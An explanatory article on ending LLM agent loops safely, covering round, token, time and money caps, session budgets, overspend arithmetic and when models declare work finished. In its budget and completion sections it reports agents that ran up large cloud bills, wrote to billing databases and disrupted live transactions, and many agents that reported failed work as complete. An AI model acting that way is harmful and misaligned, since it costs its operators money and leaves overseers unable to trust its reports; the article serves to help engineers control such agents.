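# Stop conditions, budget controls and quarantine of unsafe outputs in iterative model reasoning loops

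## What a reasoning loop is and what can end it

A reasoning loop is a process in which one or more language models work on a task in repeated rounds, using the results of earlier rounds. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. One request to a model yields one reply, which is enough for many tasks. A loop makes further requests to check and improve that reply. An ordinary program outside the models, called the controller, starts each round, applies any checks the developer has written, and tests the stop rule, the condition that determines whether the loop continues.

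Microsoft's *Termination*, a guide to the company's AutoGen library for building teams of models, warns that a run can go on forever without a stop rule. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes working with five to ten agents at once and being happy to delegate a task fully only when its stopping conditions are very clear. Besides ending the loop, a developer must also keep unsafe or suspect outputs away from later rounds, because each round reads what earlier rounds wrote and can carry their mistakes forward.

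### Four kinds of loop

In a writer-critic loop, one model drafts an answer, another comments on it, and the writer revises the draft using the comments. The writer and critic can be the same model under different instructions. *Self-Refine* (2023) describes a loop in which a single model drafts, writes feedback on its own draft (ideally naming the phrases to change) and then rewrites. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback contains a stop signal the developer asked for.

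In a multi-model debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again. Chaganti, in *Group chat workflows in Microsoft Agent Framework*, compares this kind of exchange to a committee meeting. The controller acts as the chair. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for multi-model systems, a few lines of code can pass the turn from one participant to the next, and another line can end the conversation once it holds four messages. Developers can also use a model as the controller. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a manager model that assigns work to specialists, checks progress after each round and makes a new plan when the team stalls.

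Code allows a stricter check than a critic's opinion. In a generate-test-repair loop, a model writes a program, the controller runs it against tests, and the model receives the failures and writes a new version. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a loop in which the program must reproduce a sample of recorded state changes to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The loop ends when a program reproduces all of them, or after a set number of repairs (five by default).

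An agent that calls tools needs no separate critic to end its loop, because the model doing the work ends it by replying without a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, for the controller to run a command, read a file or search the web. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent fixing failing tests. In the first round, the agent runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the code and the test file. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. It then reports the fix in plain text, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives nearly the same rule, defining a final output as text of the required type with no tool calls.

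### What each round reads

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes. The context is everything the model reads before it replies, including instructions, the task, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. Each model has a context window, which is the maximum combined length of the context and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives limits of up to a million tokens, depending on the model.

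The model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, stay the same throughout the loop, and OpenAI describes each text request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. The model appears to remember earlier steps because the controller sends their text again.

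This has a price, which a toy example in Microsoft's guide makes visible. A writer and a critic work on a haiku about the weather in Paris. The first call reads 30 tokens. The fifth reads 279, since by then the prompt holds everything both models have written. Over the five calls the models write 264 tokens and read 794. More generally, suppose a task takes *p* tokens, each round makes one call, and each round adds *m* tokens to the history. Round *n* then reads *p* + (*n* − 1)*m* tokens, and *N* rounds together read

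*Np* + *mN*(*N* − 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of rounds. With a task of 200 tokens and 500 new tokens per round, the model reads 8,700 tokens over six rounds and 35,400 over twelve. Providers can store repeated text and charge less for it, but it still takes up room in the context window.

The controller does not have to send the whole history back to the model. Self-Refine appends all the earlier drafts and feedback to the prompt so that the model can take them into account. In the code-repair loop in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, each repair request contains only the specification, the current code and the current failures, so a bad idea from the first round reaches the third only if it is still in the code. A controller can also rewrite the history. OpenAI lets developers attach a function that edits the complete input just before each call, and Anthropic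 lets them supply earlier "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

Stopping and quarantine both depend on this arrangement, and neither requires the model to do anything. The controller ends a loop by making no further calls to the model. If a safety check flags an output as unsafe or suspect, the controller quarantines it by leaving it out of the next context and storing it where people or checks can inspect it.

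The controller's power depends on how much of the text passes through it. OpenAI and Anthropic can both store a conversation on their own servers, so that the controller sends only the new messages. When a context nears its limit, many systems replace the older messages with a summary, which may drop details, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* notes. The summary may also preserve the gist of something the controller meant to remove. An agent that can write files can also save a note in one round and read it in another.

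### The ways a loop can end

Stop rules differ mainly in the signal they use.

- The model declares completion: it replies without a tool call, or a critic writes an agreed word such as "APPROVE". In a code loop, passing the tests does the same job.
- A hard cap fires: the controller counts rounds, tokens, seconds or dollars and makes no further call at the limit.
- The answers converge: successive drafts, or the answers of several models, differ by less than a small threshold for a set number of rounds, the patience window. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests this rule for texts that a model keeps revising.
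- The expected gain falls below the cost: *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats each round as a fixed price paid for a chance at a higher score, and the loop stops when the chance is no longer worth the price.
- A statistical test decides: the controller gathers evidence round by round and stops once it passes a level that the developer fixed in advance.
- A safety check halts the loop: OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls that can stop a run.
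- A person intervenes, by pressing a stop button or by rejecting an action that the agent has proposed.

Most working systems combine several stop conditions. AutoGen lets developers join them with OR or AND. A loop that stops at ten messages OR at the critic's approval will end by the tenth message even if the critic never approves. With AND, the loop runs until both conditions hold, so if the critic never approves, it continues past the tenth message with no limit.

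Human intervention can also pause a loop without ending it. In OpenAI's approval procedure, the controller holds back a sensitive tool call and saves the state of the run, then resumes the same run once a person has approved or rejected the call. If a controller defers instead, it ends the loop without acting and passes the case to a person.

### Stopping too early and too late

Any stop rule will end some loops too early, leaving the answer unfinished, and others too late. If the developer of the test-fixing agent had allowed only two rounds of tool calls, the loop would have ended after the agent read the code but before it changed any of it.

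It is often hard to tell whether a stop comes too early. In Microsoft's haiku example, the first cap is three messages, including the user's request, so the run ends just after the critic's first comment. The critic wrongly objects that the opening line, "Gentle rain whispers", has four syllables instead of the required five. Microsoft continues the run so that the writer can revise, but the first draft already had the right form, and the extra round replaced one correct line with another. Whether a stop comes too early depends on how good the answer is, which the controller rarely knows. It has to rely on a signal, such as a critic's comment or a score, that can be wrong.

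Stopping too late wastes time and money. This is most obvious in the loops that Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) warns about, where an evaluator keeps finding minor faults and a generator keeps revising the text long after its quality has levelled off. Stopping too late can also make the answer worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) points out that a repair can damage a correct answer, so past some point further rounds lower the share of correct answers.

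A little arithmetic shows when that happens. Suppose that, over many tasks, a share *q* of the answers is right before the next round, and that the round corrects a wrong answer with probability *r* and spoils a right one with probability *d*. Afterwards the share of right answers is

*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*r*,

which is higher than *q* only if *q* is below *r*/(*r* + *d*). Take a loop that corrects 30% of wrong answers per round and spoils 10% of right ones. If half the answers are right, another round raises the share to 60%. If 90% are right, the same round lowers it to 84%. The dividing line is 75%. A loop that helps a weak model on hard questions can thus do harm when a strong model runs it on easy ones, with no change in the loop itself.

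Tuning a stopping rule mostly trades the error of stopping too early for the error of running too long, or the reverse. If a developer lengthens the patience window from two rounds to three, fewer loops will stop during a chance lull, but every loop that had truly finished will run for one more round. Reducing both errors at once requires a better signal, which usually takes extra work to obtain, such as running a second model to judge each draft or writing a set of tests.

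### Ending the loop and choosing the answer

A stop rule determines which round is the last. Which round's answer the user receives is a separate choice, and in many loops it is left to a default. Self-Refine, for example, returns the latest revision. That can go wrong in the haiku run, where the cap leaves room for one more message after the critic approves the revised poem, and the writer uses it to thank the critic. If the controller returned the last message, the user would receive the thank-you message instead of the poem. A loop can also end with nothing to return. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports that an agent reached its limit on rounds with some of the work apparently done, and that neither a final answer nor the last tool result could be retrieved.

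*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes a small loop. A writer model answers a question from a few retrieved passages, a critic comments, and the writer revises, with a controller allowing at most six rounds. One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera; the reference answer is no. The four drafts were 16, 82, 110 and 162 words long. A judge, which was another call to a language model, scored them 0.54, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

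With the six-round cap alone, the user would receive the sixth draft. A convergence rule ended the loop at round four, so the user would receive the fourth, although the judge had scored the third slightly higher. One of the rounds the rule cut off scored higher still, at 0.66. Differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence of quality when the judge is a noisy model, and the fourth draft may well have been as good as any. To choose among the drafts deliberately, the controller would have to keep them all and have each one judged, and any mistake by the judge would then directly affect which answer the user receives.

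## Hard limits on rounds, tokens, time and money

A hard cap is the simplest stop rule because the controller only has to count. Unlike an advisory budget, the cap holds even if the model ignores it. A cap on rounds also guarantees that the loop will end, as long as each round ends. The drawback is that the developer has to pick the number in advance and the controller applies it without looking at the answer, so it can stop a loop that is one step from success.

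### What each unit catches and misses

Rounds are the easiest thing to count. A cap of ten will stop an agent that keeps repeating a failing step, but it is a poor guide to cost because rounds vary so much in size. With a context window of a million tokens, ten rounds can use anything from a few thousand tokens to about ten million. One round can also contain many actions. In *Budgets*, a tutorial on Anthropic's hosted agents, Avilla (2026) asked an agent for a report on a software market. The agent began with a script containing a list of queries, and ten web searches followed within about fourteen seconds.

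A token cap limits spending on long replies and on a context that grows with every round, but not on anything the agent pays for besides text. Avilla's agent had spent $0.12 by the end of those searches, although the printed counts show only 471 tokens read and 606 written. Anthropic charges a cent per search, so the searches probably made up most of the bill. An agent with access to a cloud account can spend much more, because a tool call of a few dozen tokens can rent a server that is billed by the hour even if the model writes nothing further.

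A money cap can count tokens and paid tools in one limit, which makes it the natural choice for a developer worried about the bill. But it is slow to stop a stalled agent, because a stalled agent costs very little. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of running time for its hosted agents, on top of their tokens and searches. At that rate, an agent that made no model calls while waiting for a hung program would take 125 hours, or just over five days, to use up a $10 budget.

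A time cap can stop a stalled loop, but this depends on when the controller checks the elapsed time. *Budget*, a guide to the spending limits in Docker's agent toolkit, describes a time limit that the controller checks only between rounds, so it does not interrupt a model call or tool that has already started. If a tool never returns, the loop never reaches the next check, so the tool needs its own timeout.

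Time caps also miss fast bursts of spending. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, describes one case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which Pogorelec (2026) reports in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* and Churchill (2026) covers in more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a database's marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. No attacker was involved, though an attacker can set off the same kind of loop on purpose.

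Those figures work out to roughly $3.30 a call and at least four calls a second. At that rate, a ten-minute time cap would have allowed more than $8,000 in spending. A $100 cap would have triggered within seconds, after about thirty calls.

Even a spending cap would have limited only part of the damage, because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and disrupted live transactions. A wrong ledger entry may use very few rounds or tokens and little time or money, so limits on these may not prevent it. Churchill recommends letting such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them. Churchill also recommends limiting the rate of calls and having the agent stop and ask for help when it meets an error it cannot resolve.

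Because a cap in each unit misses different failures, a developer can set several caps and stop the loop at whichever is reached first. A limit of 30 rounds, $5 or 20 minutes would catch the repeated step, the burst and most stalls, but not the bad ledger entry.

### How a session budget works

Anthropic's *Session budgets* details how to cap the money spent by agents that run on Anthropic's own servers. A session is one run of an agent, with its history and files. It can contain several threads, which are separate lines of work that different agents carry out at the same time.

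1. The developer sets a cap in dollars when creating the session. The developer can change the cap later, but cannot add one to a session that started without it.
2. As the session runs, the platform keeps a running total called the list cost. This includes tokens at each model's public price, web searches at $10 per 1,000 and running time at $0.08 per hour.
3. Before each model request, the platform compares the total with the cap. If the total is lower, the request goes ahead.
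4. A request that carries the total past the cap still runs to completion. The thread then pauses before its next request.
5. Once every thread has paused, the session goes idle and reports that it has reached its budget. Its history and files stay in place.
6. If the developer raises the cap above the amount already spent, the session picks up where it stopped, with no new instruction to the agent.

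A total calculated from list prices is easy to reproduce, but it can differ from the bill. If a customer with a 20% discount sets a $10 cap, the session will pause after they have paid about $8.

A paused session still accepts messages that complete work already under way, such as the result of a tool that the developer's own program was running or a person's answer to a request for approval. The platform records the result without calling the model. It rejects a new message from the user because that would start new work. This distinction is sensible because if a tool has already sent a payment or changed a file, the history should contain that fact when the session resumes.

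All the threads in a session share one budget with any second model they call for advice. Threads have no individual caps, so one busy thread can use up the money the others need.

A platform can enforce a dollar limit only if it has a price for each model. Anthropic won't create a session with a budget if any of the session's models lacks a public list price. Engineers call this failing closed, because the system blocks work it cannot check. Docker instead fails open. It leaves models without a known price out of the total and warns the developer that some spending is missing. A developer who runs a private model under Docker's cap therefore has to enter its price by hand for the cap to cover it.

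### How far spending can pass the cap

The platform checks spending before each request and lets the current request finish, so the final cost can exceed the cap. Anthropic gives the example of a session capped at 50 cents that pauses at 53 cents. Avilla set a cap of $0.10 for the market report, and the session paused at $0.12. For a single thread, the excess is at most the price of one request.

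With several threads the excess can be much larger. Take a session with a $10 cap and eight threads, each of which can have a request costing up to $0.40 in flight (sent but not yet finished). Suppose the total stands just below $10. All eight threads pass the check and send their requests before any of the new charges reach the total. If every request costs the full $0.40, the session ends at

$10 + 8 × $0.40 = $13.20.

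With a cap of *C*, *k* threads and a maximum price per request of *c*, spending can reach *C* + *kc*. The excess, *kc*, does not depend on the cap, so it is proportionally larger for small caps. With a $1 cap, the same eight threads could spend $4.20. A developer who must not spend more than $10 would have to set the cap at $6.80. The price of a request also tends to rise as the history grows, so the developer should estimate *c* from the last rounds of a long run.

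A controller could avoid the excess by reserving money before it sends each request. It can calculate the request's maximum price by counting the tokens in the context and limiting the length of the reply, provided it can also limit any tool charges. It sends the request only if this price, plus the money already spent or reserved for other requests, fits under the cap. When the reply arrives, the controller releases whatever the request did not use. Churchill argues for a check of this kind, which refuses any call that would cross the limit. However, the controller will sometimes hold back a request that would have fitted.

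### Round limits and budgets in other toolkits

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish toolkits for running an agent loop inside a developer's own program, and both call the round limit `max_turns`. OpenAI's default is ten turns, according to Tessl's copy of the documentation for version 0.6.0. Anthropic's toolkit has no limit by default, and Anthropic warns that the loop will then run until the model finishes on its own.

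Developers can also easily miscount rounds by one. The agent that fixed three failing tests used three rounds of tool calls, then a fourth round without any to report the fix. According to one version of Anthropic's guide, the fourth round counts toward the limit, so with a limit of three the agent would get the tests to pass but the run would end in an error with no final response. According to another version, only rounds with tool calls count, so a limit of three would be enough. Setting the limit one higher than the number of tool-call rounds needed is safe under either version.

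When a run exceeds the turn limit in OpenAI's toolkit, the controller raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, which ends the developer's program unless the program has code to handle it. Anthropic's toolkit returns a result marked `error_max_turns`. It also has a money cap, `max_budget_usd`, and according to the toolkit's *Changelog*, the session terminates when spending exceeds it. Anthropic's money cap for sessions on its own servers pauses the session instead, so a developer who moves an agent from one to the other will need to rewrite the code that runs when the cap is reached.

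Docker lets developers cap money, tokens and working time together, either for the whole run or for named groups of agents. The token count includes cached text, which the provider charges less for. The clock runs only while agents are working, so time the user spends reading doesn't count. When a budget runs out, Docker stops the work, and the developer must edit the configuration file to go past the limit, whereas reaching the limit on rounds brings up a prompt that offers to continue.

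Docker's budget applies to a session and carries over from one user message to the next, but the counters are kept in the server's memory. If the server restarts, they reset to zero, even when the session's stored conversation and recorded costs are restored. Suppose an agent with a $5 cap crashes the server each time it has spent $4, and another program restarts the server and resumes the conversation. The agent could keep spending without triggering the cap. To enforce a cap across crashes, the total must be stored on disk or with the provider.

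### How spending gets around a cap

A cap limits spending only within its scope, so starting a new session can get around a per-session cap. Anthropic's customers can set up a deployment, which starts sessions on a schedule or in response to events. The deployment's budget applies to each session separately. With a $20 budget and one session an hour, the deployment can spend $480 a day without any session going over its limit. Docker also gives each new session a fresh allowance. To limit daily spending, the developer needs another cap on the account or project.

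Sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task, raise the same problem inside a single run. If each had its own $5 budget, twenty of them could spend $100 in addition to what the main agent spends. Anthropic and Docker therefore make all the agents in a session share one budget by default. According to Docker's documentation, loops that start many helpers most need a ceiling.

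Software may also raise the limit automatically. Avilla suggests that when a session reaches its budget, the platform can notify a supervising program, which decides whether to raise the cap. This is useful if the program checks for progress. If it always adds another $5, the session pauses briefly each time but has no overall cap. Automatic changes to a customer's account can have a similar effect. AIChief, summarising reports in The Register, describes the Sydney developer Isuru Fonseka waking up to charges of about 17,000 Australian dollars despite believing there was a $250 cap. Google's systems had moved the account to a higher billing tier, which raised the limit. The charges came from unauthorised calls to Google's Gemini models, not an agent loop, but the same raised limit would have applied to a runaway loop on that account.

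Many developers also mistake an alert for a limit. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that billing data at Amazon Web Services (AWS) can lag actual use by up to 24 hours. The accounting agent did its damage in less than an hour. AWS lets customers attach automatic actions to a budget, but those actions rely on the same delayed data, so they may take effect only after the money is spent.

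In InfoQ's main example, an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly applied the same set-up file, which duplicated everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to a credit card. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. The story may not be entirely genuine. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026) notes that some readers suspected an impostor of writing part of the operator's side of the conversation, and that the figures for the servers and the bill came from the agent's own statements. Either way, the delay in the billing data is real and would let an agent with the same access run up a similar bill.

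AWS records server launches within minutes, sooner than the charges appear on the bill, so an alert on launches can reach a person while there is still time to act. Better still, the account's owner can forbid the agent from launching large servers at all. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own account with such rules in place. A ban on large servers limits the size of any one mistake before the agent has spent anything. It does not limit the number of small servers, so the owner still needs a cap on the total.

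### Should hard caps be the default?

Most of these failures happen only if a developer leaves out a cap or chooses the wrong one. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Willison (2026) argues that services that charge by use should have a hard monthly cap by default. Customers could opt out by ticking a prominent box that accepts responsibility for any further charges. Willison reasons that agents have made it much easier to create programs that call paid services or rent computers, including for people who have never had to watch a cloud bill, and that a warning email doesn't stop charges from building up while the customer is asleep.

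The usual objection to hard budget limits is that businesses do not want them to shut down running services. A shop whose website goes down during its busiest week may lose far more than it saves. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, though this is probably truer of small businesses than large ones. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers stole its access keys. A $100 cap would have caused that agency almost no trouble in ordinary months. A large retailer has much more to lose from an outage, but it can also afford staff to choose its limits.

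The objection is also weaker when the cap covers less. If a company caps each run of an agent, it can stop one runaway loop while its website and other agents keep running. Google Cloud's Spend Caps, introduced in July 2026, apply to particular services within a project, so a customer could in principle cut off model calls and leave the rest running. The limit AWS announced in September is less selective, because a project that reaches it stays paused for that month. AWS has so far offered this limit to only some customers.

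Letting an agent continue doesn't always protect the business either. The accounting agent was disrupting live transactions, and a cap that stopped it early would have kept the service running better. The case for a default cap is strong for agent loops, particularly those that can pause and resume. It is weaker for a whole account that also serves customers, where a cap set too low could cause an outage. Willison's opt-out leaves the choice to the customer but requires them to make it before the bill arrives.

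### Unfinished actions and lost work

A cap can end a run between two steps that belong together. If the test-fixing agent reaches its limit after editing the code but before rerunning the tests, the developer is left with an untested change. The risk is greater when the agent's actions affect systems outside the loop. If the agent sends a payment and the run ends before the controller saves the result, a developer who restarts from the older history will have an agent with no record of the payment, and it may pay again. Stopping the loop also doesn't stop services the agent has already started, so a rented server keeps adding charges until someone switches it off.

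The controller can reduce these risks by letting an action finish and saving its result before stopping. It should also record how the run ended. In Anthropic's toolkit, the result of a capped run includes the model's last stop reason. Anthropic says this may show that the model had just requested a tool call or that it had finished its reply. If it had requested a tool call, the developer should check whether the action took place before trying again.

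Losing the text of the run is easier to prevent. The developer who reported the lost work in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution* also tried one more round of tool calls and got the same error. The lost work may be in the error itself. According to OpenAI's reference for the toolkit, the error can carry a record of the run, including the items the agent produced and the model's raw responses. With the toolkit, the developer's program has to read and store that record, whereas OpenAI also has a hosted service that saves an agent's progress on OpenAI's servers.

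Saved history may contain nothing a user can read. When Avilla's session reached its $0.10 cap, the agent had made eleven tool calls but had not written a message. A controller can guard against this by reserving enough of the budget for one last call, with tools switched off, in which the model summarises its findings and the remaining work.

The reserve has to cover the history that the model reads as well as the summary it writes. With a 200-token task and 500 new tokens per round, the history reaches 6,200 tokens after twelve rounds, so a 300-token summary needs a reserve of 6,500 tokens. After six rounds, it needs only 3,500. The controller should therefore recalculate the reserve before each round and make the final call for the summary as soon as another ordinary round would use part of the reserve. If it waits until the budget has run out, the summary may be impossible. Docker's toolkit,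 for example, will not call a model to condense the history after that point.

A low limit on the length of each reply can prevent a final answer too. In the forum thread *Errors received with Agents SDK*, a developer who wanted a less talkative agent capped its replies at 100 tokens and got an error message that the model had produced no final response. The limit applies to every reply, including the last, so the developer would do better to ask for brevity in the instructions and cap total tokens separately.

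Pausing preserves the most work. Avilla raised the market report's cap from $0.10 to $5, and the agent continued from its first searches, read more sources and wrote the report for a total of $1.83. The original cap was deliberately low, but the gap shows how far off a guess can be when a task has no obvious end. If a cap is too low, a pause delays the run until someone decides whether to continue, while a final stop with no saved state loses all the work.

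A person or program must decide whether the work is worth more money before a run resumes. If neither is available, the controller should return the partial result, clearly labeled. Docker records a budget stop separately from an ordinary finish, along with the limit reached and the amount spent. In tests of an agent's performance, Docker can mark a run as passed even though it ended at its budget, so without this record a developer could mistake a run the controller cut short for one the agent completed.

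## Letting the model pace itself and declare the work finished

A hard cap is usually a backstop. Most agent loops end before they reach one, when the model replies without a tool call.

### The default ending

The sample loop in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* checks each reply's `stop_reason`, a label for why the model stopped writing. If the label is `tool_use`, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. With any other label, it returns the reply and ends. That label is normally `end_turn`, meaning the model finished its reply on its own. But the loop also returns refusals and replies that hit their length limit, so a developer who copies it should handle those cases separately.

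Nothing in this code checks the work. The model that did the work also decides when it is finished, using the same context. If it misread the specification in the first round, it will probably judge the result by that misreading.

A model can even stop for reasons that have little to do with the task. Claude, Anthropic's model, sometimes returns an empty reply marked `end_turn` right after a tool result. One common cause is text such as "Here's the result" that a developer adds after each tool result. The history then shows the user speaking after every tool call, and Claude ends its turn to fit the pattern. Sending the empty reply back doesn't help. Anthropic recommends removing the extra text or, as a last resort, adding a new message such as "Please continue".

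### How a task budget works

A model may judge better when to finish if it knows how many tokens it can use. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget that covers everything Claude does in response to one user message, even across several requests. The developer sets the budget, which must be at least 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers then insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and update it as Claude writes and reads tool results.

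The budget counts Claude's thinking, tool calls, tool results and final text, but it counts each of them only once. Anthropic gives the example of a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens:

| Request | Tokens sent to Claude | New tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 (thinking and a tool call) | 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 6,800 (a 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 of thinking and a second call) | 88,200 |
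| 3 | about 13,000 | 7,200 (a 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report) | 81,000 |

The controller resends the history each time, so it sends about 20,800 tokens in all, but the budget falls by only 19,000. The gap grows quickly in longer loops. Twelve rounds that each add 500 tokens to a 200-token task would use about 6,000 tokens of the budget, while the model would read 35,400. A task budget therefore tracks new work and is a poor guide to the bill.

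Long runs often require replacing old messages with a summary. If Anthropic's servers do this mid-task, the tokens already used still count against the budget. If the developer's own program does it, the servers have no record of the deleted text, and the countdown would go back up unless the developer sends a `remaining` value. With a budget of 128,000 tokens and 45,000 tokens' worth of deleted messages, that value is 83,000.

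This value should leave out anything still in the history, because the servers count that themselves. If the program in the audit example lowered `remaining` after every request while also resending everything, the servers would subtract the first 11,800 tokens twice, and Claude would finish with about 69,000 tokens showing instead of 81,000. On a tighter budget, this error could make Claude stop too early.

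Claude can keep working after the countdown reaches zero, and Anthropic says it may occasionally do so to finish an action when stopping halfway would cause more trouble. The `max_tokens` setting is enforced, but it limits only a single reply, so the controller still needs a hard cap on the whole run. To choose a task budget, Anthropic suggests measuring typical runs without one and starting at the 99th percentile of their token use.

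### Do models use budget information well?

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes budget forcing, an early method of controlling how long a model thinks. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Reasoning models write out their thinking, produce a marker to end it, and then answer. To shorten the thinking, the program running the model inserts the marker at the limit, and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question and found three.

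Budget forcing raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which is only two more correct answers out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Telling the model its limit in the prompt worked much worse than budget forcing. The model stayed within a token limit in two of five test runs, while budget forcing succeeded in all five. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total token count barely changed. A countdown removes the need for the model to count its own tokens, which Muennighoff and colleagues found their model couldn't do reliably even after being trained to do so.

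Later researchers made budget forcing gentler. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) makes the end marker more likely as the thinking nears 95% of its budget, and forces it only at the limit. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a token learned by trial and error. With Anthropic's current models, developers choose an effort level, which affects how thoroughly Claude reasons at each step, but Claude itself decides when and how long to think.

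In agents, the number of tool calls often matters more than the length of the thinking. In the Google-led study *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a search agent difficult research questions without telling it how much of its budget was left. It averaged 13.8 searches per question with a limit of 30 and only 14.2 with a limit of 100.

The researchers then added a line after each tool result showing how much of the budget the agent had used and how much remained. With a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, about what the uninformed agent achieved with limits of 100. The gain was much larger in programming. On 500 real software problems with a limit of 50 tool calls, the share solved rose from 36.8% to 55.4%, though the agent made about 46 calls per problem either way. Because that average is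 close to the limit, many uninformed runs probably ended before the agent finished its fix.

The agent also received advice on how to use the number, such as searching broadly while at least 70% of the budget remained and narrowing down later, so these experiments don't show that the number alone was responsible. Liu and colleagues also note that models often underestimate how much they are using. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), one of the successors, relies less on the model's own pacing. It adds a planner that forecasts which tools the agent will need and what they will cost, and keeps the agent within a strict money budget.

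The Google study also tested whether an agent can tell when it has found the answer. In a fuller version of the system, the model checked each proposed answer against the question's requirements and could accept it, keep looking or change course. Accuracy was 18.7% when the agent stopped at the first accepted answer. It was 24.6% when the agent used the rest of its budget for new attempts and a judge chose among the accepted answers. In at least some cases, the model had accepted a wrong answer when further attempts could find a right one.

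### Stopping too soon and running on

The most widely used figures on stopping failures come from the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe as a list of 14 failure types drawn from more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven frameworks. Step repetition accounts for 15.7% of the failures, ignorance of the stopping condition for 12.4% and premature termination for 6.2%, according to the figures repeated in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). These are percentages of all recorded failures, not of runs.

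A newer analysis by IBM Research and UC Berkeley, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs in which agents diagnosed faults in computer systems. It reports an average of 2.6 types of failure per run for Gemini 3 Flash. Cemri and colleagues give 5.3 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and class not knowing when to stop as a fatal failure. Repetition is less serious, since it appeared in more than half of Gemini's successful runs as well as its failed ones. A controller that stopped at the first repeated step would therefore end many runs that were going to succeed.

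Some loops fail to stop, or stop too early, because of bugs in the controller. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes an AutoGen user whose program kept running after the receiving agent terminated and a user of another toolkit whose chain stopped after the first agent.

Agents can also keep going when they have good reason to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added obstacles to solvable programming tasks that the agent could not remove, such as a read-only folder. The agent gathered enough evidence to know that it needed outside help in 98.6% of these runs, but it still used up its budget of 80 steps in 33.5% of them.

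The agent had no obvious way to end the run except by completing the task, which was part of the problem. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool made almost no difference to one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely called it. Agents also handed over a few tasks when the run would have recovered without help.

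A countdown can cause the opposite error. Claude thinks less as its task budget runs down, and Google instructs the agent to check one critical fact or finalise its answer once less than 30% of the budget is left. This is sensible if the limit is real, but if the developer guessed too low, the agent will cut its work short unnecessarily.

Agents also stop early with plenty of budget left. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine leading models series of programming requests, with two to four hours for each. Only 12% of the failed attempts ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 26%, the agent listed specific faults or missing features and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. In 52%, it reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems.

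### When "done" is not done

The same study shows how little a report of completion proves. Agents reported completion without reservations in 73% of the attempts that passed and 52% of those that failed. Since 35% of all attempts passed, the chance that such a report was true is

0.35 × 0.73 / (0.35 × 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.52) ≈ 43%.

When a model reports that its work is finished, the chance that it is finished rises only from 35% to 43%. These reports are more reliable from some models than from others. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported completion, its work passed 74% of the time, compared with 57% across all its attempts. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 18% and 14%.

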